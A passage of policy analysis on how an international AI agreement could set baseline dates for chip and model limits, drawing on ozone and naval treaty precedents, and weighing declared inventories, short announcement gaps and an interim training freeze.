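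Basing limits on future levels of production gives countries a reason to produce more before the limits are set. When governments tightened limits on a later group of ozone-damaging chemicals in 2007, they based developing countries' allowances on average levels in 2009 and 2010. Factories therefore had two years to prepare and a reason to increase output. An AI agreement that based each country's chip allowance on its stock at signature would have the same flaw, because countries could raise their allowances by stockpiling chips before they signed.

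Negotiators would also have to agree on when a model counts as finished. Before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States proposed scrapping the Japanese battleship Mutsu as incomplete. Japan had commissioned it weeks before the conference and insisted on keeping it. Japan kept the ship under a compromise that let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. Completion is even harder to define for a model, because developers save usable versions during training. An agreement could instead count the operations performed by the baseline date, but the evidence would be the laboratory's own logs, which it could alter.

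Limits on stocks directly address what countries build up in a rush before an agreement takes effect. The naval treaty listed by name the ships its parties would scrap. Inspectors could similarly watch chips being destroyed, but they could never be sure that a country had deleted every copy of a model. A limit on stocked models might therefore work better as a ban on running them in monitored data centres. Limits on stocks would also require the leading country to give up the most. Scher and colleagues accept that even their draft, which leaves existing chips and models in use, would require the United States to give up its technological lead.

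Declared inventories are useful with any of the other remedies, but publishing them gives rivals information. When OpenAI released its perplexity figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A government would worry that an adversary could use a list of its data centres to choose targets. It could share the list only with inspectors or the other government, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the coordinates of nuclear forces under START I. But if one side later found that the other had left out a large cluster, the damage to trust might be worse than if neither had declared anything.

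The right length for a short gap depends on the cap and on how fast laboratories can train. A laboratory can't start and finish an oversized run if the gap is shorter than

cap ÷ daily training compute = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²⁴) = about 32 days

for the laboratory in the example. With 500,000 chips the limit falls to six or seven days. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations, even the laboratory with 100,000 chips would need only eight hours, so no practical gap would be short enough. Runs already in progress are a separate problem, which negotiators could handle with a clause like the one BIS wrote for Huawei's unfinished chips. They would have to decide whether to let those runs finish, and a laboratory expecting that clause would start its run early.

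An interim freeze looks like the best of these remedies for a training cap, because it prevents the most lasting kind of gain and leaves time to build up inspections. Governments could begin with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to find. A laboratory in the middle of a large run would lose far more from a freeze than one that has just finished. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in March 1958, when it had just completed a series of tests and the United States was about to begin a major one. Any proposal to freeze AI training will face the same suspicion that its timing was chosen to benefit the proposer.

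A freeze also needs an end, and publishing the end date gives laboratories another date to plan around. They could prepare data, code and chips for a training run that starts as soon as the freeze ends. The freeze could instead last until the full agreement enters into force, and anyone who wanted to leave sooner would have to give notice. But a government that expected to gain from the freeze would then have little reason to finish the negotiations.
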